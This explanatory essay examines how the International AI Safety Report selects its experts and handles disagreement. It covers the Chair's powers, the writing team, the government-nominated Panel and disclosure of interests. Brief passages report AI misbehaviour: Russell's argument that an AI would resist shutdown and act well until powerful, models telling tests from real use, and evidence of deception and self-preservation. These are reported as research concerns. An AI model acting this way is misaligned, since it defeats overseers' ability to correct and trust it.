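# How the International AI Safety Report Chooses Its Experts and Handles Their Disagreements

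## What the Report is and who commissioned it

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI, such as the AI behind ChatGPT, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they carry and how people can manage those risks. The British government commissioned it in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start. About thirty governments nominate experts to advise on it, as do the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

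Reports like this are called scientific assessments. The people who write them review existing research rather than run experiments, judge how far to trust it, and tell ministers and officials what researchers know and what remains uncertain. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023), then Britain's prime minister, named the IPCC as the inspiration for doing the same with AI.

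Writing the Report requires judgment about which papers to include, how much weight to give a company's tests of its own product, and what to print when two competent researchers contradict each other. Few ministers can check the papers themselves, so they depend on the people who make these decisions.

### The commission at Bletchley Park

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society attended. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists "a fragmented and incomplete understanding of frontier AI" (the most capable models of the day) as one key problem raised before and during the meeting. Participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year, but they differed over which risks to address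 first. They saw misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing, though some suggested that AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality might also be an urgent threat.

Governments were under pressure to act on the technology but had no shared way to describe its dangers. On the summit's first day they had signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose agenda, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, included "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks". A joint review of the evidence was a modest first step that would give every government the same starting point without obliging any of them to agree on what to do next.

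On the second day of the summit, the EU and 29 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement Britain issued as chair of the summit, records the agreement and sets out its terms. The planned report would summarise the best existing research and produce no new material. It would identify where more research was needed, make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and be published before the next summit.

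The summit countries supported the Report, and by Sunak's account each promised to nominate experts. The UK, as host, chose Bengio to lead it and committed to providing the staff. Bengio later wrote of a "mandate by world leaders", which fairly describes the political backing, but the document that set out the mandate is a statement by the host government. No treaty or UN resolution established the Report, and the summit countries did not vote on who should lead it.

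### The rules of February 2024

Three months later, on 1 February 2024, the rules appeared in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of 33 short paragraphs subtitled "principles and procedures". It opens with two aims. The first is to give countries a shared, science-based picture of how safe advanced AI systems are, and to keep that picture current as the field moves. The second, which serves the first, is to produce up-to-date syntheses of the scientific literature on what these systems can do and what risks they carry, and to assess the scientific basis of current discussions about them.

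The drafters intended these procedures to be temporary. The organisational and procedural parts apply to "the first two iterations of the first report", and the UK government was supposed to have the whole document reviewed and updated before any further report came out. It is unclear whether this happened. As of July 2025, the change log of the web page that contains the rules, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), showed only a new list of panel members.

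Under the rules, reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations". This is presumably because governments that regulate AI in very different ways can more easily endorse a common account of the evidence than a common policy programme.

Avoiding policy recommendations is harder than it looks. The first publication, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 and covered only technical ways of reducing risk, leaving policy interventions aside. Yet its conclusion made a mild recommendation by invoking the precautionary principle, describing "an urgent need to broker consensus", and calling for resources to study the risks and deal with them. The promise had also become slightly looser by January 2025, when *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) stated that it "does not recommend specific policies".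 The word "specific" has stayed in since then.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing the problem policymakers face when they describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. They leave the choice to the reader. The ministers who contribute forewords can take positions, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing power and data "essential" in his.

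### The editions so far

The series was called the "State of the Science" report at Bletchley, then the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and has been called the International AI Safety Report since January 2025. Bengio and the writers count the 2025 Report as the first edition, the 2026 Report as the second, and the Interim Report as an early version of the first.

| Publication | Date | Summit it was written for |
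|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | None |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | None |
| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 |

The Report's publication is timed to the summits. Under the 2024 rules, the full version of the first report was due in the last quarter of that year, but the writers finished it on 5 December 2024 and it came out the following month, in time for the Paris summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the dates of the Seoul and Paris summits. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release from Bengio's office carried by PR Newswire, gives the date of the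 latest edition and its link to the Indian summit.

The two Key Updates are short reports on particular developments. Bengio's office said in another release, PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), that they exist because the field moves too fast for one report a year.

The number of named experts has grown from 75 in the Interim Report to 96 in the 2025 Report and more than 100 in the 2026 Report. They fall into a handful of bodies:

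- The Chair, Bengio, has the final decision on scope, writers and wording.
- The writing team drafts the text; in 2026 it had more than 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers.
- The Senior Advisers, 24 established researchers in 2026, among them the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, guide the writers and comment on drafts.
- The Expert Advisory Panel (the Panel) consists of the nominees of governments and international organisations, who advise the Chair on content.
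- The Secretariat organises the work from two places, the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

Companies and civil society groups also review a draft, though they belong to none of these bodies. The Panel's membership has changed slightly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States had a member in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the 2026 list.

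The UK commissioned the Report and houses most of its Secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. In the forewords of both 2024 and 2025, Bengio wrote that it had been important to secure the UK government's agreement that the scientists would have complete independence. In *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page releasing that edition, the UK government stated that there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

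### What happens to the series next

Britain was not meant to run the Report permanently. Under the 2024 rules, the Secretariat was to explore options for the years after 2024, with the hope of announcing a plan before the second publication. The result was an interim arrangement, which the UK government announced on its page for the 2025 Report. It had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and Bengio would continue as Chair "for 2025". The Report has since moved from the government's website to its own, where officials said future reports would appear.

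As far as the public record shows, nobody had announced a next edition, a Chair for it or a permanent host by early December 2026. The series may still continue, but planning for the 2026 Report began in February 2025, a year before publication. On the same schedule, a successor due in early 2027 would be nearly finished by now.

In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington, named three possible hosts for the Report that it considered plausible "if imperfect". The network of national AI safety institutes would be the natural body to take over a British-led project, but its own future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work well, but its membership was somewhat exclusive. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was less geopolitically contentious. Carnegie was wary of giving the job to the UN, which it expected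 to produce a broader report of its own. It thought the narrower report might lose its speed, focus and independence if one organisation ran both.

The UN has since set up that broader effort, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety and culture, and describes a problem very like the evidence dilemma: by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The two projects remain separate, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Report partly to complement the UN's work. But Bengio has a leading role in both, and only one has its own institution behind it, so governments could reasonably ask whether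 they need to keep paying for two. Carnegie argued in 2024 that they do, because a small technical report can come out faster than anything the UN produces. That argument still looks sound, but it depends on someone taking responsibility for the Report.

### Three levels of disagreement

The Interim Report shows disagreement within the Panel, among the contributors as a whole, and in the wider field of AI research. Bengio and the other contributors have never claimed to agree with one another or to represent a consensus in the field.

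When a Panel member nominated by a government or an international organisation objects to the draft, the 2024 rules have the Chair and the Secretariat try to reach consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have a differing view printed. One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, did so in the 2024 Interim Report. Seoighe found the general tone "excessively negative" and asked for future editions to cover human rights assessments and the range of regulatory approaches.

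The Report's contributors include the writers and Senior Advisers as well as the Panel, and disagreement among them is recorded only in a collective sentence. "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major," the contributors wrote in 2024, and they repeated it almost word for word in 2025. They did not say who disagreed or about what. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote more mildly that contributors "differ on some points". The rules give the Chair the final say over the wording but include no other procedure for a writer or Senior Adviser who dissents.

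Most researchers in the wider field did not work on the Report. When experts in the field disagree, the rules require the Report's writers to acknowledge "where and why" and to present the debate objectively. In 2024 the writers called research on general-purpose AI "not yet settled science". They reported, for example, that some experts thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

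Whether people agree at one level is poor evidence of whether they agree at another. The Panel can let a draft through with no printed objections while researchers remain deeply split over its contents, and Seoighe's complaint about tone did not depend on any scientific dispute.

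## How the Chair, writers and Senior Advisers are chosen

The British government chose the Chair, and the Chair chooses almost everyone who drafts or guides the text. In a statement that Mila published in November 2023, Bengio said he was honoured to have been "appointed by the UK Government". The rules of February 2024 contain no procedure for selecting a Chair, no term of office and no way for the other countries to replace one. The UK government announced in the notes to editors of a press release that it was keeping Bengio on for 2025.

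### What the rules leave to the Chair

Under paragraphs 16 to 20 of the UK government's rules, the Chair appoints the Senior Advisers and a group of writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise". These appointments must follow the general principles, one of which is that the process be "inclusive of experts across a breadth of views". The Chair alone is responsible for the finished text, although contributors share the credit for it.

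Under paragraphs 26 to 30, the Secretariat handles the administration of recruiting writers and advises the Chair on whom to pick and how to make the text suitable for a policy audience. It also assembles the Panel with the governments concerned, collates the Panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Its staff can influence the text by suggesting names and coordinating edits, although their duties are mostly clerical on paper and give them no formal say over it.

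The rules do not require advertising, a shortlist, scoring of candidates or approval of the Chair's choices by an outside committee. They set no minimum for any region or discipline. The Chair judges how broad the range of views should be, and nobody has the job of checking the result.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) criticised this arrangement in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, the Carnegie paper that proposed hosts for the Report. They objected that Britain had set the procedures "unilaterally" and given the Chair full editorial control, and that only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part. But they called such limits inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project, and they praised the diversity of the writers. Some of them had ties to the project. Kwan Yee Ng was already a writer, Scott Singer became one for the 2026 Report, and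 the Secretariat list for the 2025 Report includes the name of Claire Dennis, joint first author.

Speed is the best argument for letting one person choose. The Interim Report came out about three months after the rules, which left no time for thirty governments to propose and negotiate over writers. Pouget and colleagues themselves warn that involving policymakers in drafting can slow the work and dilute the findings. Speed was a strong argument in 2024 but a weaker one for the 2026 Report, which took a year to prepare.

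### The call for writers

Bengio's team issued an open call for writers, though the rules don't mention one. Mila posted it on 16 February 2024, two weeks after the rules appeared. The *Call for applications* offered one to two weeks of paid, full-time work that March, with co-authorship. Each recruit would draft one or more sections of up to ten pages, revise them after comments from the Panel and others, and check them again after "central writers" had edited them.

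Applicants had to be close to finishing a PhD or have equivalent experience, and be able to write clearly for policymakers. They could not be employees of commercial companies, and they needed ties to a leading academic programme or a civil society organisation working on AI. Mila encouraged applications from under-represented groups, including citizens of countries with little voice in AI policy.

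The call asked for expertise in misuse, systemic risks, the evaluation of advanced models, or risk management. It did not mention bias, copyright or the environment, although the Interim Report has sections on all three. Bengio's team presumably already had people for those subjects or found them another way. Mila did not publish how many people applied, who judged the applications or which of the writers came through the call. Mila listed Sören Mindermann, the Interim Report's scientific lead, as the contact.

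No similar notice seems to exist for the 2025 or 2026 Report. The University of Cambridge reported that Tiancheng Hu, one of its PhD students, was its only researcher "selected" for the 2026 writing group and co-wrote the section on current capabilities, but it did not say how Hu was chosen. Hu's seniority is consistent with the 2024 threshold.

The lead writers changed in stages. Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, who led the writing of the first two publications, advised the Chair during planning for the 2026 Report, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants. The Second Key Update of November 2025 lists both as interim leads for 2026. The permanent lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, are not listed as contributors to the Interim Report or the 2025 Report. Bengio has not publicly explained how he chose them.

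### What "over 100 experts" means

Each edition comes with a headline number of experts. The contributor lists allow a count by role:

| Role | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Panel | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Writing team, including leads | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Advisers to the Chair | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Senior Advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Total by this count | 76 | 96 | 92 |
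| Total stated | 75 | 96 | "over 100" |

Bengio left himself out of the total of 75 in 2024 but included himself in the total of 96 a year later. The Panel supplied about 43% of the names in the first total and 34% in the second.

The 2026 figure of "over 100 independent experts", given by Bengio and colleagues, is harder to explain, because the same roles add up to only 92. Adding the 14 members of the Secretariat gives 106, but they are civil servants at a British government institute, so it would be odd to call them independent. Adding the 71 people thanked as informal reviewers instead gives 163, which makes "over 100" surprisingly low. The reviewers seem the likelier explanation, since they are experts and did give the writers guidance. Either way, the 2026 total is not comparable with the previous year's 96, and the apparent growth between the two editions comes from a change in who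 is counted.

No government nominated the people who write the Report, though some accounts make it look more official than it is. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) says the Report involved "96 international experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD", but those countries and organisations nominated only 33 people. Bengio invited the same confusion at the start by promising, in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, that the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in its writing".

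### Who came back and where they work

All 16 writers of the Interim Report stayed on for the 2025 Report, but only 13 of the 28 people in the 2025 writing group returned as writers for the 2026 Report. Of the 33 members of the 2026 team, 20 were new, including both lead writers and all three chapter leads. Only four of the original 16 wrote for the 2026 Report: Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Vasilios Mavroudis and Ng. Three of those who left, Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, became informal reviewers.

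The Senior Advisers have changed much less. Nine left after the 2025 Report, but 23 of the 24 advisers in 2026 had served before. The newcomer was Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

Universities employed 17 of the 30 people on the 2025 writing team and 14 of the 33 in 2026, while the number from think tanks and independent research groups rose from nine to 12. Some of these organisations, such as Demos and the Carnegie Endowment, work on many subjects. Others, including Apollo Research, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, exist largely because their founders thought advanced AI posed serious risks. Groups of this second kind do much of the relevant research, so the report could hardly leave them out. But people who choose to work at them have usually already decided that the risks are alarming, or at least important enough to work on.

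The writing team is geographically narrow. Nine of the 14 university writers in 2026 worked in the United States. Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, appears to have been the only writer whose employer was based outside Europe and North America. The 2025 team also had Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The 2026 Senior Advisers included two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, one from Brazil and one from Chile. Advisers from Nigeria and South Korea served in 2025 but not in 2026. An employer's location is a poor guide to a person's nationality or outlook. Still, the wide spread of countries in the Report's publicity comes mostly from the Panel, whose members do not draft the text.

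### How far the contributors disagree

The Senior Advisers vary more in their opinions than in where they are based. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has been a Senior Adviser since 2024, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that people cannot specify everything they want from a machine, and that a capable machine pursuing the wrong objective would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Geoffrey Hinton, a Senior Adviser since the 2025 Report, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That May, he, Russell and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

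Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, has been a Senior Adviser for every edition, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor joined the writers in 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything. They argue that organisations adopt new tools slowly and do not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they warn that policies designed to contain a superintelligence, such as keeping powerful models in a few hands, would concentrate power and leave everyone more vulnerable.

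The two pairs disagree about more than dates. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a dangerous system will usually show that it is dangerous in some minor job before anyone trusts it with a major one. This works only if a system's behaviour in low-stakes settings is a fair guide to how it will behave later. Russell's argument gives a reason to doubt that, because a system with the wrong objective may benefit from behaving well until it has more power. The 2026 Report is relevant here because Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use.

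The Chair also picked contributors whose views fit neither side neatly, which suggests that agreement was not the only aim. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, both writers of the 2026 report, helped write, argues that people could lose control of their future without any machine rebelling, as economies and states come to need them less. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Senior Adviser, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years.

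The contributor list does not show how much influence sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor had. Narayanan comments on drafts, and Kapoor was one of 24 ordinary members of the 2026 writing group, below the lead writers, chapter leads and core writers. Contributors share credit for the whole report, and the list does not match writers to sections. The public cannot see what either man objected to or whether his objections changed the text.

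### A Chair with strong views

Bengio has taken a public position on the most contested question in the Report. In October 2025, four months before the 2026 Report, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported his claim that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own. In July 2026, as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, he said in a press release reported by Xinhua that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

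Bengio also runs LawZero, a nonprofit that gives him a stake, though not a commercial one, in the Report's findings. According to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, he launched it in June 2025 with $30 million to build "non-agentic" AI, meaning systems that do not pursue goals of their own. In *Introducing LawZero*, he explained that he was responding to evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in today's most advanced models. The Report assesses how strong such evidence is and how well existing safeguards work. A finding that the evidence is strong and the safeguards are weak would help LawZero raise money.

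Some of his appointments also strengthen the objection. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which Bengio co-wrote and *Science* published in May 2024, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. His co-authors included Mindermann and five of the 2025 Report's 32 Senior Advisers: Hinton, Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Those five are a small minority of the advisers, and all are eminent enough to earn a place on any such list. Mindermann's position mattered more because, as scientific lead, he worked on the whole text.

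No named critic appears to have publicly accused Bengio of choosing contributors to suit his views. The closest published complaint came from Ireland's Panel member, who objected to the tone of the Interim Report, not to the choice of writers. Pouget and colleagues called the same report's account of the risks "sober yet prudent".

It would also be hard to find a better-qualified Chair with no opinion on AI's dangers, because anyone who knows the field well enough to lead the work has probably formed one. A Chair who dismissed the dangers would face the same objection from the other side. Bengio tries to keep his roles separate. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 Report, he said he was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair, when he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. He did the same when he was asked whether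 anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and answered, "I really don't know."

The separation is not complete. In the same interview, without such a label, Bengio said that risk management was falling behind AI's progress and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". A minister would reasonably take that as the Report's message. The Interim and 2025 Reports stated that they did not represent the Chair's views, while the 2026 Report states only that it does not "necessarily" represent them. The newer disclaimer is more candid, because the Chair has the final say over the text.

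I would expect any bias to show in emphasis more than in error.

Reviewers are more likely to catch a false sentence than to notice that a topic got six pages when another Chair would have given it two. Having a second body appoint even a third of the writers would answer the objection better than the Chair's own restraint could.

### Two hosts for the Secretariat

Both hosts of the Secretariat have ties to the people behind the Report, since the AI Security Institute is part of the British government and Bengio founded Mila. For the 2025 Report, the institute supplied eight of the ten named staff and Mila supplied two. For the 2026 Report, the institute supplied nine of the 14 and Mila supplied five. No one on the Secretariat works for a third country or an international organisation.

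The British institute also has a professional interest in the Report, because it tests advanced AI models and the Report assesses the value of such tests. In 2024 the Secretariat thanked the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, for feedback on the Interim Report, so the organisation that housed the Secretariat's staff also commented on the text.

However, Bengio and the UK government have promised independence with each edition, and the rules give the Chair, not any official, the final decision on wording. Bengio and colleagues also state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the 2026 Report. Taken literally, that conflicts with the 2024 rules, under which the Chair prevails if the writers disagree with him. Either way, the British government has no formal power over the content, and there is no public evidence that its officials have altered a finding. Informal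 influence is harder to rule out, because the Secretariat does not publish the advice it gives on whom to appoint.

### What contributors disclose

Principle 7 of the rules requires reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". In practice, the contributor lists give each person's name and employer, and sometimes a note about a job change. For example, Paul Christiano advised on the Interim Report before joining the US AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung did so before joining Meta. Bengio's 2026 entry includes LawZero.

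Naming a person's employer does not disclose their consultancy fees, shareholdings, past jobs or research grants, or show whether several think tanks depend on the same donor. The 2026 list gives only "Independent" for Clare and Girish Sastry.

The European Commission publishes declarations of interest for the members of its scientific panel on AI, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the members nominated as their chair. The 2026 Report lists him as an informal reviewer but gives only his name.

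Tucker, Dignum and colleagues made a similar complaint about the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They noted that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and that the IPCC has a standing committee review them in confidence. The UN panel had published no individual declarations. They also thought its emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of its most prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. They objected that readers could not tell whether the emphasis was a considered judgment or a result of who happened to be on the panel.

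The five critics were not writing about the Report, and part of their criticism fits it less well because its rules at least make clear who decides. Their criticism about declarations applies in full. At the end of their article, the critics disclosed one author's earlier role on a UN advisory body and the grants that support their laboratory. The Report's contributor lists include no comparable disclosures for the people who write it.

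## The government-nominated Panel and its right to object

The Panel is the only group of contributors that Bengio does not pick. Governments and international organisations nominate one person each, and under paragraph 23 of the UK government's rules, those nominations alone determine who takes part. The rules set no qualifications for nominees, do not require them to be independent of the governments that chose them, and give the Chair, who controls the report's text, no power to reject them.

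### Who gets a seat

The Panel's rules gave one seat to each nation "present" at the Bletchley Park summit and one to the UN. They put the number of national representatives at 31, which is correct only if the EU counts as a nation. A later list of the Panel's members, which the UK government updated on 4 July 2025, refers instead to the 30 nations "invited" to the summit. The OECD joined for the 2025 Report, bringing the Panel to 33 members.

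Paragraph 25 calls for a review of the membership after each summit. In practice, the representatives have changed but the countries rarely have. Summits followed in Seoul and Paris, but by the time of the 2026 Report no country had joined the original 30, which came from the guest list for a two-day meeting in 2023. Africa has three seats (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), as does Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico).

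It is also unclear whether nominees speak for their countries or for themselves. The rules call them "nominated representatives". The Philippine lawyer Jocelle Batapa-Sigue (2025) described her country's nominee, Dominic Ligot, as its "expert representative", which suggests both. Bengio and colleagues count the nominees among the "independent experts" who guided the 2026 Report, and state in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A nominee's comments therefore don't commit anyone, but a government chose the nominee and in many cases also pays their salary.

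### Where the members work

The 2025 Report has the best list for sorting Panel members, because every seat was filled and Bengio gave each member's employer. Job titles from the July 2025 list help with the unclear cases.

| Employer | Members | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries, leaders' offices and chief science advisers | 11 | Canada, France, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK, US |
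| Other public bodies, such as regulators, research funders and advisory councils | 6 | Ireland, Israel, Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Ukraine |
| International organisations | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |
| Universities | 5 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, India, South Korea |
| Research institutes and policy centres | 5 | China, Germany, Indonesia, Rwanda, Spain |
| Companies | 3 | Japan, Mexico, Philippines |

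By this count, 20 of the 33 members worked for a government, another public body or an international organisation. Some placements are debatable. For example, the Chinese Academy of Sciences is both a state and a research institution, and the Dutch member's council both does research and advises ministers. Officials would still be in the majority if a few people were moved between rows.

The officials held a range of government posts. Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer. Italy's Andrea Monti was a legal expert for the undersecretary responsible for digital policy, and Türkiye's Ahmet Halit Hatip ran his ministry's department for EU and foreign relations. Britain's Chris Johnson was chief scientific adviser to the department that contains the AI Security Institute. The British government therefore has a seat on the Panel and also houses most of the Secretariat.

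Officials are useful on the Panel because someone who has argued over a draft can explain the finished text to a minister far better than a press release can. The July 2025 list makes this part of the job, stating that members "will share and promote the findings of the report" at home. But a member may have to promote a text that he or she tried and failed to change, which is a bigger problem for a civil servant than for a university professor.

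An official can also rely on other people's expertise. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Ciarán Seoighe, then Ireland's member and a senior manager at the state research funder, described himself as a conduit for Irish AI researchers and named Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University. If other members work in the same way, the Panel draws on many more people than it lists, though the public cannot tell whose opinions a nominee is passing on. Leavy was also a Senior Adviser for the 2025 Report, so her views could reach Bengio both through Seoighe and through her advisory role.

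The three members from companies are harder to reconcile with the Chair's policy. For the Interim Report, Bengio "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives" to avoid conflicts of interest. Yet the Panel that commented on that report included Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, Ligot of CirroLytix, and José Ramón López Portillo of Q Element. Governments had nominated them, and Bengio had no say in their selection.

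The conflict was probably minor, since none of the three firms was a leading developer of general-purpose AI. But the rules would not stop a government from nominating an executive of a leading developer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended admitting no more than three experts with industry ties to each of the UN panel's working groups, and hearing from companies through a separate council.

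### How the membership has changed

The Panel has been much more stable than the writing team. Twenty-four people served on it for the Interim, 2025 and 2026 Reports. Between the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, only Britain and Kenya changed their nominees.

Turnover rose after the Paris summit. In July 2025, when planning for the next edition ended, Australia and the Philippines had no nominee. Australia's seat later went to Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the report. By February 2026, seven of the 33 seats had changed hands since the 2025 Report. Seoighe had left, and Aoife McLysaght, an Irish geneticist, appears to have replaced him.

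The 2026 Report, published on 3 February, lists 29 countries on the Panel, and the United States is no longer among them. Saif Khan held the American seat for the first two publications. ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) identified him as a senior adviser at the US Department of Commerce. By July 2025, more than five months after Donald Trump returned to office, the seat had passed to Abby Warren, the department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, so the change of president did not by itself end American participation. The First Key Update in October 2025 and the Second in November both still described a Panel of 30 countries.

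Bengio confirmed the absence that week, saying that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Neither he nor the US government gave a reason, and the Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment.

The United States may have disliked something in the text, or it may have wanted fewer international commitments. It had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The second explanation seems likelier, because a government with a specific complaint could have asked for its objection to be printed. But that would have kept the country's name on the Report, which the US government may have wanted to avoid.

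Bengio's word "sign" is puzzling because the published rules don't mention a signature. Members advise and are listed by name. Perhaps the Secretariat asks each government to confirm its listing before publication. If so, a government could withdraw its support by declining, an option that the rules don't mention and that would attract far more attention than a footnote.

Earlier editions referred to nominees from "30 countries" and named the international organisations separately. The 2026 Report refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is accurate, because there are 29 countries and three organisations, but a reader could easily miss the loss of a country. The contributor pages do not mention a departure. The abstract that Bengio and colleagues posted three weeks later gives the number of nations as 29.

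The loss probably made little difference to the content, because many of the writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 draft. The loss matters more for how governments receive the Report. The Panel was meant to give them a shared account of the evidence, and the government with the most direct authority over the leading AI companies no longer has its name on it.

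### What the Panel can do

Under paragraph 24 of the rules, the Panel should meet at least twice while each report is being prepared. Bengio chairs the meetings, and members give feedback on drafts. They also have some influence before a draft exists. In the Interim Report, Bengio thanked them for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for later commenting on the full text.

The Panel has no vote and no veto. The rules set no quorum and do not provide for the Panel to make decisions as a body, so a member gains no formal power by persuading the others. If all 33 members disliked a sentence, they could only advise the Chair to change it, as any one member could. Under line-by-line approval, by contrast, governments must agree to each sentence of a summary before publication.

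Official descriptions of the Panel's role have become more modest. When the UK government introduced the members in February 2024, it promised that they would engage regularly with the Report "to build a broad consensus" on AI safety research. Since the First Key Update, the contributor pages have stated that the Panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Panel nor the Report endorses any policy or regulatory approach. No one has publicly explained the new wording. It seems meant to protect members from accusations at home that they signed up to another country's policy agenda. If it was meant to reassure nervous governments, it did not reassure the United States.

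Taken literally, "technical feedback only" would also rule out much of what Panel members might reasonably want to discuss. In 2024, for example, Seoighe had raised two questions that are not technical, namely whether the report was too gloomy and whether it should describe laws that governments could pass.

The Panel's weak powers are defensible. China and the United States both had seats until 2026, and with a veto, either could have removed most of the interesting sentences about, say, military uses or its own companies or the other's. The drawback is that a government can disown a text it had so little control over. The right to a printed objection is a compromise, since it lets a member dissent without blocking anything.

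### From objection to footnote

Paragraphs 31 to 33 set out what happens when Panel members disagree about a draft.

1. The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus on the content.
2. If the Panel's meetings do not produce one, the Chair makes the final decision on the substance.
3. The Secretariat then shares a near-final version with the Panel.
4. A member who still disagrees may have a differing view noted in the Report, either in a footnote or in an appendix.

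Suppose a Panel member says at a meeting that a draft exaggerates how much AI could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The writers might satisfy her by adding a caveat about the small number of studies. But if she wants the claim removed and another member wants it strengthened, Bengio has to choose. If the claim is still in the near-final text some weeks later, she can let it stand or ask for a note. The note will not change the claim, but readers of the Report will see that her country's nominee did not accept it.

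This right is probably most valuable as a threat. A Chair who wants to present ministers with a united Panel has a reason to accommodate a member who might otherwise publish an objection. That gives members a little bargaining power beyond their formal powers. The threat is limited, though, because Bengio has never claimed that the contributors all agree, so one more published disagreement would not embarrass him much.

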